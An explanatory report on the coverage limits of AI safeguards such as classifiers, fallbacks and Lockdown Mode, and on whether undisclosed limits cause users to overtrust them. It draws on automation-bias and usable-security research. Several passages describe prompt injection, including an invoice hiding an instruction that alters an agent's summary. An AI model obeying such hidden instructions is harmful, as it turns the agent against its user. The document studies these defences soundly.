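# False security and the undisclosed limits of AI safeguards

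## What AI safeguards do, whom they protect and what users are told

People have a false sense of security when they believe they are safe from a harm that their protection does not prevent. This is a standing concern in usable security, the branch of computer security that studies how ordinary people understand and use protective tools such as private browsing and encrypted messaging. AI systems like ChatGPT and Claude now raise the same concern. Their developers have built in safeguards, which are measures in a deployed system meant to prevent harm, but have only partly published the limits of these safeguards. Users have to guess at the rest and may overestimate how well they are protected.

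A safeguard's coverage is the set of harms, requests or attacks that its developer built it to act on. The boundary is the edge of that set, and it is undisclosed when the developer does not tell users where it lies. People overtrust a safeguard when they rely on it more than its performance warrants, and undertrust it when they rely on it less. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the safeguard's performance.

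### Policies, refusals, classifiers and modes

Most safeguards start from a written content policy, which sets out what the system should and should not help with. One way for the developer to put the policy into effect is to train the model to refuse. Such refusals have become much harder to get around, though some attacks still work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier training, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI tested the model alone, so the result doesn't reflect anything the company adds around it in the finished product.

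Many of the safeguards around a model are classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label a request or an answer as allowed or not and can trigger a block. In the traditional method, which OpenAI described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under the written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without receiving the policy as input. A newer type, the reasoning classifier, takes in the policy text together with the content and works out how the policy applies. It is slower and costs more to run, and OpenAI found that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Users can learn from the policy what the developer meant to cover, but a classifier trained on examples may draw the boundary elsewhere.

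Developers also shift the boundary on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and blocking more broadly catches more of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra band of blocked requests the "safety margin". In August 2026 the company narrowed the margin for biology questions on its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that interventions fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users who had worked out the old boundary by trial and error in July now had outdated information.

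When a classifier flags a request, the system may refuse it or use a fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. Restricted modes instead remove features before anything has gone wrong. ChatGPT has an optional one called Lockdown Mode, which limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off the mode in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, these restrictions are meant to close routes an attacker could use to extract a user's data.

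### One request on its way through

A user might ask GPT-6 Astra why a respiratory virus is failing to grow in a laboratory culture. This help is dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or a weapons programme. OpenAI lists troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments among the things it restricts for ordinary users.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse disallowed biology requests, and also trained in a second, more cautious boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk situations. Meanwhile, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This one does, so a slower reasoning classifier compares the response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. In some higher-risk uses, the system also checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes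 while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. An account that repeatedly triggers these checks may face closer review, tighter restrictions or a ban. A researcher at an organisation that OpenAI has vetted may get the help that the company withholds from everyone else.

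SecureBio, an outside group that tested Astra's biological safeguards, found that the protected system refused 82.9% of the requests the group had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. About one in six marked requests therefore got some kind of answer, although SecureBio had noted when testing the previous model that such answers vary widely in risk. A user could make two mistakes about the safeguard, thinking either that it never misses within its coverage or that it covers more than it does. The two-stage check looks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so if the user had asked for help with an investment scam, another layer would have had to stop it. Both mistakes are overtrust, but only the second is a false sense of security in the strict sense.

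Claude Fable 5.2 would probably handle the virus question differently. Its classifiers run on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a flagged biology question goes to the weaker Opus 5, and that the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no substitute answer. For programmers who use the model through the API, the interface that connects other software to it, the switch does not happen by default.

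### Protecting the user, and protecting others from the user

Every check on the virus question is meant to protect third parties from the user. Official work on safeguards has often considered only this kind. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from models.

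Other safeguards protect the user. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude conversations that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and when it finds them, a banner appears with links to helplines. This detection system is separate from Claude. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, once the banner has appeared, it does not return for about two hours. A user who doesn't know this could easily take the absence of a second banner as a sign that the conversation has become safer. ChatGPT has an optional feature that goes further. If automated monitoring and then trained reviewers judge that a user may be at serious risk of suicide, OpenAI notifies a person the user chose in advance. In *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells people "not to rely on this feature alone for safety".

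Some safeguards defend against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a website, email or document are meant to turn an AI agent against the wishes of the person using it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company uses classifiers to scan untrusted content for such instructions when Claude operates a web browser, and another classifier checks each action before the agent performs it. Google uses a separate model to vet the actions of the agent in its Chrome browser. Neither company presents the problem as solved, and Anthropic warns users that its browser extension "still carries inherent risks".

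Some safeguards protect both users and other people. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra looks for an agent that is about to delete a user's files without permission, and the company's threat model also includes an agent that attacks somebody else's systems. Most safeguards, though, clearly protect one group or the other, and this affects what overtrust would look like. A user who overrates a defence against prompt injection may leave an agent unattended in a logged-in email account, and will personally bear the loss. Overrating the weapons refusals would hardly change what the same user does. It might change the decisions of people who rely on the refusals indirectly, such as a school choosing a chatbot or an official deciding whether a model needs outside testing. Studies of ordinary users will mostly leave out these decision-makers.

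### What the developer publishes and what the user sees

Users can learn a safeguard's limits from the developer's documentation or infer them from watching how the safeguard acts. Each source may or may not be available, regardless of the other, which gives four cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The user sees the safeguard act | The user does not see it act |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer documents the coverage** | A pharmacy's chatbot declines to give a dose for a heart drug and links to the full list of medicines it will not discuss. | An email assistant deletes hidden instructions from messages before summarising them. Its security page explains this and adds that it does not check attachments. The summary carries no notice. |
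| **The developer does not document the coverage** | A homework chatbot sometimes replies that it cannot help. No published page lists the subjects that set this off. | A coding assistant gives deliberately weaker answers on certain subjects, with no notice and no published account of which subjects they are. |

The bottom right cell contains invisible interventions, safeguards that change or weaken an answer without telling the user. The user gets no sign of what these safeguards cover. In the bottom left cell, the user has only scattered refusals to go on. A safety margin makes these a poor guide to what the safeguard is meant to cover, because the refusal of a harmless question may suggest much wider coverage than the developer intended.

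Real systems fit the cells only roughly, because some safeguards are documented more fully than others. Anthropic has published a detailed list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from those its Fable 5 classifiers should always block, such as writing ransomware, to those they should allow, such as debugging. It also names subjects these classifiers do not address, including scams that involve no malware. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards is long, but it summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. It also matters where a safeguard is disclosed. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* contrasted Fable 5's openly announced fallbacks with a further safeguard, on AI development work, that Anthropic described in the system card.

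Whether users can see a safeguard act depends as much on the product as on the safeguard. When Fable 5 was new, Anthropic's coding tool sent flagged prompts to a weaker model and noted the switch in a separate log, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the API, the same flag produced a plain refusal, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts. Coverage can also vary by product. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised agent actions does not cover Astra in one of the company's older APIs.

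### A claim that evidence could test

The grid records what developers publish and what appears on the screen, but not what people believe. A folk model, a concept from usable security, is a simplified, shared belief about how a threat or a protection works, which people use to decide what to do. The researcher Rick Wash identified eight folk models of security threats among home computer users, and *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) builds on that work to study what people think private browsing is for. Researchers have begun to study people's beliefs about chatbots too. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) cites a study that found three distinct ideas among ChatGPT users of how the system generates its answers, and two of how it improves through training. Those ideas concern how the system works, whereas a folk model of its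 safeguards might be "if this were dangerous, it would have refused."

The claim that undisclosed limits cause overtrust is true only if three conditions hold. People must believe that a safeguard covers more than it does. They must act on that belief by taking a risk or dropping a precaution. And the missing disclosure must have caused the belief.

Each link needs a different kind of evidence. To test the first, a researcher has to know both what people believe and what the safeguard covers, and its coverage is hard to establish when its limits are undisclosed. The second link requires observed behaviour, or at least a credible report of it, since a person can hold an inflated belief for years without acting on it. The natural test of the third is to compare people who have learned the limits with similar people who have not. An inflated belief can also come from a reassuring product name,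 the developer's reputation or habits carried over from other software. If people still hold it after being clearly told the limits, non-disclosure was not sustaining it, and publishing more would do little good. Interviews, experiments and records of deployed systems bear on different links, so the later evidence is judged by which of the three it can support.

In a hypothetical case, an accountant turns on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and concludes that hidden instructions can no longer affect her work. She uploads a stranger's invoice, a malicious instruction inside it alters the summary, and she pays the wrong amount. The first two links hold because her belief was too broad and she acted on it. The third fails because OpenAI states on its help page that instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still lead to an incorrect answer, so she overtrusted a safeguard whose limit was public. If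 OpenAI had omitted that statement, her mistake might seem to result from non-disclosure, but showing that it did would require comparing her with accountants who had read the statement and avoided the invoice.

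## Why people may read a safeguard's silence as a sign of safety

Most of the time, users can't see a safeguard doing anything. They ask a question and get an answer, with no refusal or warning. If they believe the system blocks dangerous answers, they have some reason to take this silence as a sign that the answer is safe. The strength of that reason depends on what the safeguard covers, which the developer may not have disclosed. Research on autopilots, alarms and medical scanners suggests that people will read too much into the silence, though some of it suggests the opposite.

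### How trust comes to exceed what a system can do

The usual starting point is *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automated machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on trust as well as other things, such as workload. Trust influences reliance most when the machine is too complex for its users to understand fully.

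Lee and See give examples of both overtrust and undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See hold that appropriate trust depends on both calibration and functional specificity. Functional specificity is high when people trust each part of a system for what that part can do, and low when they extend one level of trust to the whole system. A chatbot might stop nearly every request about nerve agents but have no check for investment scams. A user whose trust has low functional specificity would feel equally protected on both subjects, and without a published account of what the safeguards cover, would have little evidence that the protection differs.

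Lee and See also name three kinds of information on which people base their trust: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. Users of a safeguard with an undisclosed boundary rarely find out about its misses and know little about its process, but they usually know its purpose, because the developer advertises it. According to Lee and See, people who know the designers' intent tend to trust the automation to achieve it, and they also infer one kind of information from another. A user who knows only that a filter exists to keep people safe may therefore guess at its performance from that purpose, which doesn't indicate the filter's limits.

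### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

People leave a building when a smoke alarm rings, and go to sleep without checking for fire when it is quiet. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer called the first response compliance and the second reliance. Meyer had first suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). This meaning of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's, and is the one that fits a safeguard's silence.

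How much people comply with an alarm should depend on its positive predictive value, the probability of danger when it sounds, and how much they rely on its silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the probability of no danger when it is silent. Researchers can therefore measure excessive reliance by comparing the point at which a person decides there is danger with the point that would be best given the alarm's accuracy, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes.

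Chatbot users can spot a safeguard's mistaken refusals more easily than the harmful answers it misses. A user who asks a harmless question and is refused knows at once that the safeguard has made a mistake. When the safeguard misses a harmful answer, that answer looks like any other, and the user may never trace the damage back to it.

Mammography provides some of the most direct evidence on reliance. Detection software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, so an image without marks is its equivalent of silence. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 specialists 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in nine. For the nine unmarked cancers, only 21% of the specialists' decisions were correct, compared with 46% for 19 other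 specialists who read the same images without the software. The gap remained (33% against 54%) when the researchers excluded cancers that were probably invisible on film. They ran the unaided group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers to groups at random, and part of the gap may come from differences between the readers.

The specialists had some reason to read the absence of marks as a sign that a case was normal. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told them about the change. They may have carried over a rule that had worked well enough before, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that using the absence of marks this way could be rational.

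A newer experiment tested the same readers twice, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers interpret 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with such tools. Only six of the 60 were normal cases that the AI correctly left unflagged, so the experiment provides little evidence of how readers respond when the AI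 is right to flag nothing.

Such misses have at least two possible explanations. The readers may have noticed something odd but dismissed it because the software had not marked it, or they may have stopped looking early. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives attention the central role. It found that both experts and beginners grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with a decision aid's errors, including its failures to raise an alarm. If this holds for chatbots, publishing a safeguard's limits will not help much, because people who stopped checking answers when their attention was elsewhere would probably not start again.

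Research on language supports the other explanation, inference. People routinely work out what a speaker means from what the speaker leaves out, and they can do this with machines. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones, some with a voice assistant that shortened its alerts by omitting details the listener was expected to know. After a shortened alert, the listener's first click landed on a problem the alert was meant to indicate 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone going by the words alone. These listeners could fill the gaps from a briefing. A chatbot user may have only the belief that the system refuses anything dangerous, and may therefore take its silence as a sign of safety. Similarly, readers can find unlabelled headlines more believable once some false ones carry warnings (the "implied truth effect").

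### What an unblocked answer is worth as evidence

A short calculation shows how far wrong this inference can go. Let *b* be the base rate of harm, meaning the share of a chatbot's answers that would do harm if the user acted on them. Let *c* be the coverage, measured here as the share of those harmful answers that the developer built the safeguard to catch. The detection rate *h* is the share of covered harmful answers that it does block, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless answers that it blocks by mistake. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the risk in an answer that gets through:

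P(harm | no block) = b(1 − ch) / [b(1 − ch) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are harmful and get through. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and get through, so the result is one minus the negative predictive value.

Suppose that 5% of answers are harmful (*b* = 0.05), and that a safeguard blocks 95% of the harmful answers it covers (*h* = 0.95) and 2% of harmless answers (*f* = 0.02). These figures are illustrative. Out of 20,000 answers, 1,000 would be harmful. If the safeguard covers 500 of these, it blocks 475 and misses 25, while the other 500 pass unchecked. It also wrongly blocks 380 harmless answers. The user therefore receives 19,145 answers, of which 525, or about 2.7%, are harmful. A user who believes that the safeguard covers all harmful answers would expect only 50 to get through, or about 0.27% of the answers received, and so would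 underestimate the risk about tenfold.

| Coverage (*c*) | Harmful answers that get through, out of 1,000 | Risk in an unblocked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 810 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 525 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 240 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.27% |

The figure of 2.7% is also an average over very different subjects. Suppose the safeguard covers half of the subjects people ask about, and all subjects are equally risky. An unblocked answer then carries a risk of 0.27% on a covered subject and 5.1% on any other. A user who estimates 2.7% everywhere has calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but overtrusts it on uncovered subjects such as scams and undertrusts it on covered ones such as nerve agents. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust lacks functional specificity. A survey asking people how safe they feel overall would not detect this error.

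Better detection can make the misjudgement worse. If the developer raises the detection rate *h* from 0.95 to 0.99 and leaves coverage at one half, the true risk falls only from 2.7% to 2.6%. A user who assumes complete coverage now expects a risk of about 0.05%, so the underestimate grows from tenfold to nearly fiftyfold. A developer could therefore publish an excellent and accurate detection rate and still mislead anyone who doesn't realise that it applies only to the cases the safeguard covers.

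However, users who don't know the boundary will overtrust the safeguard in this example only if something, such as the developer's stated purpose, leads them to expect high coverage. A user who thought every coverage value from zero to one equally likely would use the average, one half, and arrive at 2.7%, which happens to be correct here. The claim that non-disclosure causes overtrust therefore depends on what people assume about coverage when it isn't disclosed.

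### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

The overtrusting user in this example is still better off than with no safeguard, because the risk in each answer has fallen from 5% to 2.7%. The safeguard does net harm only if it leads the user to act on more than about 1.8 times as many answers. Acting on 100 answers without the safeguard would lead to five harmful outcomes on average, and the user would have to act on about 182 unblocked answers with it to reach the same average.

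A user who already acts on most answers could not reach that level just by becoming less choosy, and would also have to ask more questions. Other changes in behavior can cancel the benefit more quickly. If the user used to catch half of the harmful answers by checking another source, dropping that habit doubles the harm from unblocked answers, which more than cancels the benefit. Moving on to riskier subjects has a similar effect. Once the base rate of harm reaches about 9%, an unblocked answer is as dangerous as an average answer was before the safeguard existed.

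Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The idea became prominent in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman studied the US government's safety standards for cars. He argued that drivers of safer cars would trade some of the extra safety for "driving intensity", for example by driving faster. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions.

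People can take more risks in response to a safeguard only if they know about it or at least feel its effects, have something to gain from the riskier behaviour, such as time, money or convenience, and have enough freedom to change what they do. Invisible interventions usually don't lead to more risk-taking, because users have no reason to take more risks on account of a safeguard they don't know exists. An advertised safeguard with unstated limits is more likely to meet these conditions, because users know about it, checking answers is tedious, and usually nobody makes them do it.

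*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, a 2020 article, discusses search engines that might detect illness from people's queries. Users who knew about the screening might assume that it would alert them when they needed a doctor, and so stay at home when they would otherwise have gone. The screening would hardly work for people who never searched for their symptoms, and only about 16% of users had done so before their diagnosis. The article proposes that the service tell people when it cannot screen them. It predicts this effect without measuring what users did, but it shows how a company could create false security by disclosing that a safeguard exists and could reduce it by disclosing the safeguard's limits.

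Researchers disagree about how often people compensate, and by how much. A stronger theory, which Gerald Wilde named risk homeostasis in 1982, holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a preferred level. If this were literally true in the worked example, a user who believed that each unblocked answer carried a 0.27% chance of harm would act on almost 19 times as many answers to keep the old level of risk, and would suffer about ten times the original harm.

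Evidence from other kinds of protection points to a much milder effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that criticises the whole concept of risk compensation, reports that later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people did stand nearer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was "at best partial". Studies of bicycle helmets have had contradictory results. Among those reviewed in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, one found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another found that men rode faster in helmets but women did not, and a meta-analysis found limited evidence of any negative effect. If compensation is only partial, a safeguard that covers only some risks would still leave most users better protected than before, though less well than they thought. Chatbots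 may differ from helmets, because leaving an answer unchecked takes less effort than riding faster, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

### What else users might conclude

Unknown coverage might make people more careful. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred images for a target digit. Before each image, a red or green light signaled "threat" or "no threat". In two of the groups, green lights were right 90% of the time. Students relied on the green lights in the group where red lights were right 95% of the time, but this reliance disappeared in the group where red lights were right only 75% of the time. After too many false alarms, students in that group had stopped believing the system's all-clears, even though these were just as accurate as the other group's.

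The imaginary chatbot would do worse than that system. It blocks 475 harmful answers and 380 harmless ones, so only 56% of its blocks are correct. If its users behaved like the students, they would give its silence no weight. They might not, because the students learned after every image whether they had been right. The mammogram readers also seem to have relied on the absence of marks, even though their software often marked healthy tissue. Still, the experiment suggests that when a developer cuts false refusals, as Anthropic did for biology questions in August 2026, users may start to rely more on the safeguard's silence, even though the safeguard covers no more than before.

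Users may also blame the wrong thing. Das and colleagues worry that people will take an omission as an oversight and trust the system's competence less. They also cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a person, even though they rated ChatGPT highly. When a safeguard is undisclosed, a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may decide that the model is bad at chemistry. A user whose file fails to open may blame an unrelated security setting, and lose real protection by turning it off.

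Many users may have no belief about the safeguard. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors, the "zero risk" theory of Näätänen and Summala (1976) holds that people pursuing a goal don't weigh up risks along the way. They adjust what they do until the risk seems to be nil, and then they think about the goal. A pedestrian crossing a road is thinking about the other side. Somebody asking a chatbot how to word a tenancy agreement may likewise be thinking about the tenancy, and never wonder what the system would have blocked. If an interviewer asked whether the chatbot filters out bad legal advice, this person might confidently say yes. But they could have formed that belief on the spot, in which case it would not explain why they had signed the agreement without checking it.

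## Interviews and surveys on what people think security tools protect them from

The simplest way to learn whether people overrate a protection is to ask them what it does and compare their answers with what it does in practice. Researchers in usable security have done this for decades with passwords, antivirus software, web browsers and phone apps. Their studies mostly concern what people believe, though some interviewees describe risks they took because of their beliefs. They provide much less evidence on whether a lack of disclosure caused those beliefs.

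### Eight folk models of viruses and hackers

*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) derived the eight models mentioned earlier from interviews with 33 home computer users who had no security training. Four of the models concern viruses, a word the interviewees used for most harmful software, and four concern hackers. The interviewees used these models to choose security software and to justify ignoring expert advice.

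| Folk model | What people believe | What they may conclude about protection |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Viruses do harm, but it is unclear how | Be careful in general, with no reason to prefer one measure to another |
| Viruses are buggy software | They are badly written programs, and you catch one only by running it | Careful downloading is enough, so antivirus software is unnecessary |
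| Viruses cause mischief | Somebody made them to annoy people | Avoid suspicious files and websites |
| Viruses support crime | Criminals use them to steal information | Scan regularly, because there may be no visible symptoms |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | They are young show-offs who do visible damage | A break-in would be obvious |
| Hackers are burglars | They search ordinary people's computers for financial details | Keep intruders out, for example with a firewall |
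| Hackers are criminals | They go after rich or important people | Ordinary people need not worry |
| Hackers are contractors | They work for organised crime and attack large databases | Protecting a home computer makes little difference |

Most of these beliefs are about threats, but they affect what people think a precaution covers. Someone who believes that viruses arrive only in files people choose to run will think that careful clicking protects against all viruses, so advice to install a scanner will seem redundant.

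Suppose a woman thinks of hackers as graffiti artists, teenagers who want attention, so she expects to notice if one breaks into her computer. Wash told Michigan Public (2011), a radio network, that many people reason this way, although real hackers break in without anyone noticing. Because her computer runs normally, she concludes that nobody has broken in and ignores a friend's advice to run a security scan. But an attacker may have added her machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attack other targets. The attacker wants to use her computer rather than take her files, and so has good reason to leave it running smoothly. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps like this in people's understanding of hackers. She infers that her computer is safe because she sees no damage, much like a chatbot user who assumes an answer is safe because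 it wasn't blocked.

A mistaken mental model of a threat doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Someone who wrongly pictures hackers as burglars going from house to house may still set up a firewall, and be better protected than a neighbour with a more accurate idea of organised crime. *Influencing Mental Models of Security* (Wash and Rader, 2011) makes this point in arguing that ordinary users don't have to think like experts to protect themselves. For the same reason, finding that people hold a false belief about a safeguard doesn't by itself show that the belief harms them.

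### How common the beliefs are, and whether people act on them

Wash chose his interviewees for their variety, so the interviews can't show how many people hold each model. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, therefore surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users. *Mining the Mind* (Thompson and McGill, 2017) gives the number of respondents as 1,993. The survey measured five beliefs, including that viruses create visible problems and that hackers target home computer users. Many respondents held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they took protective action.

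These respondents may have skipped precautions simply because they had no clear view of the danger, which is a different problem from a false sense of security. The survey recorded beliefs and habits at the same time, so it can't show which came first. For example, running a scanner every week may lead someone to form firmer opinions about viruses.

Thompson and McGill then asked 609 American adults to rank statements based on Wash's models. The respondents were more worried than some of the models would suggest. Of the respondents, 54% chose "anyone" as the best description of a hacker's target, and 69% ranked stolen information first among the effects of a virus. But 76% chose "lots of problems" as the main effect of hacking. Respondents who expect to notice those problems could easily make the same mistake as the woman with the botnet.

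Thompson and McGill also looked for beliefs that went together, using the technique that shows retailers that people who buy bread tend to buy milk, but found no useful combinations. The eight models may therefore be closer to a set of ideas that people combine in different ways than to eight types of person. A survey that tried to sort AI users into a few types by their beliefs about safeguards might run into the same difficulty.

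People can also keep a folk model despite strong evidence against it. Thompson and McGill recount the 1994 disaster at the Moura coal mine in Australia, where a gas explosion killed 11 miners. Signs that the coal was heating had been available for six weeks, but people at the mine believed that coal took six months to heat to a dangerous level, and they dismissed or overlooked the warnings, even though they were experts with a direct interest in being right. Computer users usually get weaker warnings, and those who take few precautions and come to no harm may see their luck as proof that they were safe.

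Most people know fairly little about computer security. When the Pew Research Center (2017) gave 1,055 American internet users a 13-question quiz, the typical respondent got five answers right, and only 1% got all 13. Teaching people more may not make them act more safely. *My data just goes everywhere* found through interviews that people with more detailed models of the internet saw more threats to their privacy, but it found no direct relationship between people's technical background and the steps they took to protect themselves.

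Feeling well informed may reduce caution. *What we think we know about cybersecurity* analysed a representative survey of 967 people and found that those who felt well informed about online safety felt less vulnerable to cybercrime and were less inclined to take security measures. This can be consistent with Wash and Rader's finding that people with weak beliefs were the least protected. Wash and Rader asked people what they believed about viruses and hackers, whereas this survey measured how well informed people felt. A person can feel well informed about online safety without having a firm idea of what a virus does.

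### What employees concluded when nobody explained the rules

At home, there is usually nobody whose job is to explain security. Employers often have a security department, but its staff may deliberately withhold information. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied workplace passwords through an online questionnaire with 139 responses and 30 interviews at a technology company and a construction company. The security staff followed a "need-to-know" principle borrowed from the military, which holds that the more people know about a security mechanism, the easier it is to attack. Both companies let employees choose their own passwords but rarely told them what made a password secure.

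The employees worked out their own answers. One thought his wife's maiden name was a good password because a stranger would be unlikely to guess it. He was picturing a person guessing, but attackers use programs that try lists of words and names. Many assumed that attackers chose victims individually, so people in unimportant jobs had little to fear. This resembles the folk model in which hackers only go after important people. One manager said hacking was not a problem because "I've had no visibility of hacking that may go on." Employees rated personnel files and email as sensitive, but often thought customer databases and financial data were less so.

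Adams and Sasse blamed the lack of information and argued that companies should abandon the need-to-know principle. Of the interview studies, theirs comes closest to tracing false beliefs to non-disclosure, because the security staff had withheld the facts that the employees got wrong. But they had no comparison group of well-informed employees. Wash later heard similar ideas from home users, who had no security department hiding anything from them, so some of the employees might have held these beliefs anyway.

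At the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were plain to see, employees took exemplary care of their own passwords. Seeing the danger may have influenced them more than an explanation would have. The technology company began running a cracking program on its employees' passwords and sending advice to anyone whose password it broke. Comparing passwords from before and after this change could have directly tested whether information helps, but the article gives no such figures.

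### Private browsing

Private browsing is a closer parallel to an AI safeguard because it protects against only some threats, though its name suggests broad protection. When the user closes a private window, the browser deletes that session's history and cookies, so someone who later picks up the device can't see which sites the user visited. Private browsing doesn't hide the user's activity from the websites, the internet provider, an employer or the government, and it doesn't help if the device already has spyware on it. Unlike the limits of many AI safeguards, these limits are public, and browsers show an explanation when a private window opens.

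Ruba Abu-Salma and Benjamin Livshits interviewed 25 people in London for *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, 19 of whom had used private browsing. Only three, all self-described security or privacy experts, could correctly explain what it was for. Seventeen of the 25 counted as technically knowledgeable, so at least 14 of those 17 could not.

| What interviewees believed or expected of private browsing | Out of 25 |
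|---|---|
| Family, friends and colleagues could not learn which sites they had visited | 19 |
| It would stop all website tracking and targeted advertising | 13 |
| The company that makes the browser could not see their activity | 12 |
| It would hide their activity from their employer | 7 |
| It would hide their activity from their internet provider | 6 |
| It would hide their activity from governments and intelligence services | 6 |

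The first belief is partly right, because private browsing protects against someone who gets hold of the device after the session. The others are wrong. Still, most interviewees did not think private browsing hid them from everyone. About a quarter expected it to hide them from their internet provider, and roughly half expected it to hide them from advertisers or the browser's maker.

The interviews also contain some of the better evidence that people act on such beliefs. One woman used Incognito, Google's private browsing mode, in a coffee shop because she thought it would encrypt her data on the public Wi-Fi. All 19 people who had used private browsing had done so while logged in to a Google or YouTube account, wrongly believing that Google's record of their searches would disappear afterwards. Six tended to use private windows to visit malicious websites. One of them said he usually ignored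 his browser's warning about a bad page and opened it in a private window because it "feels safer".

That last habit looks like risk compensation, but we don't know what the man would have done without private browsing. He might have opened the pages anyway, in which case his false belief comforted him without changing the risk. The researchers say their counts show only roughly how common each belief was among the interviewees, and that the findings may not hold for other people.

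Larger surveys suggest that the misunderstanding is widespread. In DuckDuckGo's *Is Private Browsing Really Private?*, a survey of 5,710 Americans, 76% of those who used private browsing could not accurately identify its benefits. DuckDuckGo promotes its search engine as more private than its rivals, so it gains from such a finding. Habib and colleagues (2018), who had no such product to sell, used monitoring software to observe how more than 450 people browsed and then surveyed them for *Away From Prying Eyes*. Private browsing addressed participants' worries about others who used the same computer, but participants overestimated how well it protected them from tracking and targeted advertising.

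These people were wrong about a tool whose limits were on the screen, so a lack of disclosure can't have been the only cause. The wording may have contributed. Twelve of Abu-Salma and Livshits's interviewees thought the browser's maker could not see what they did, and they cited a line in most of the explanations that says the company won't save the user's information. The line refers to the user's own device, but they thought it also covered the company's servers. In a survey of 460 people reported by the University of Chicago, many overestimated the protection even after reading a browser's explanation.

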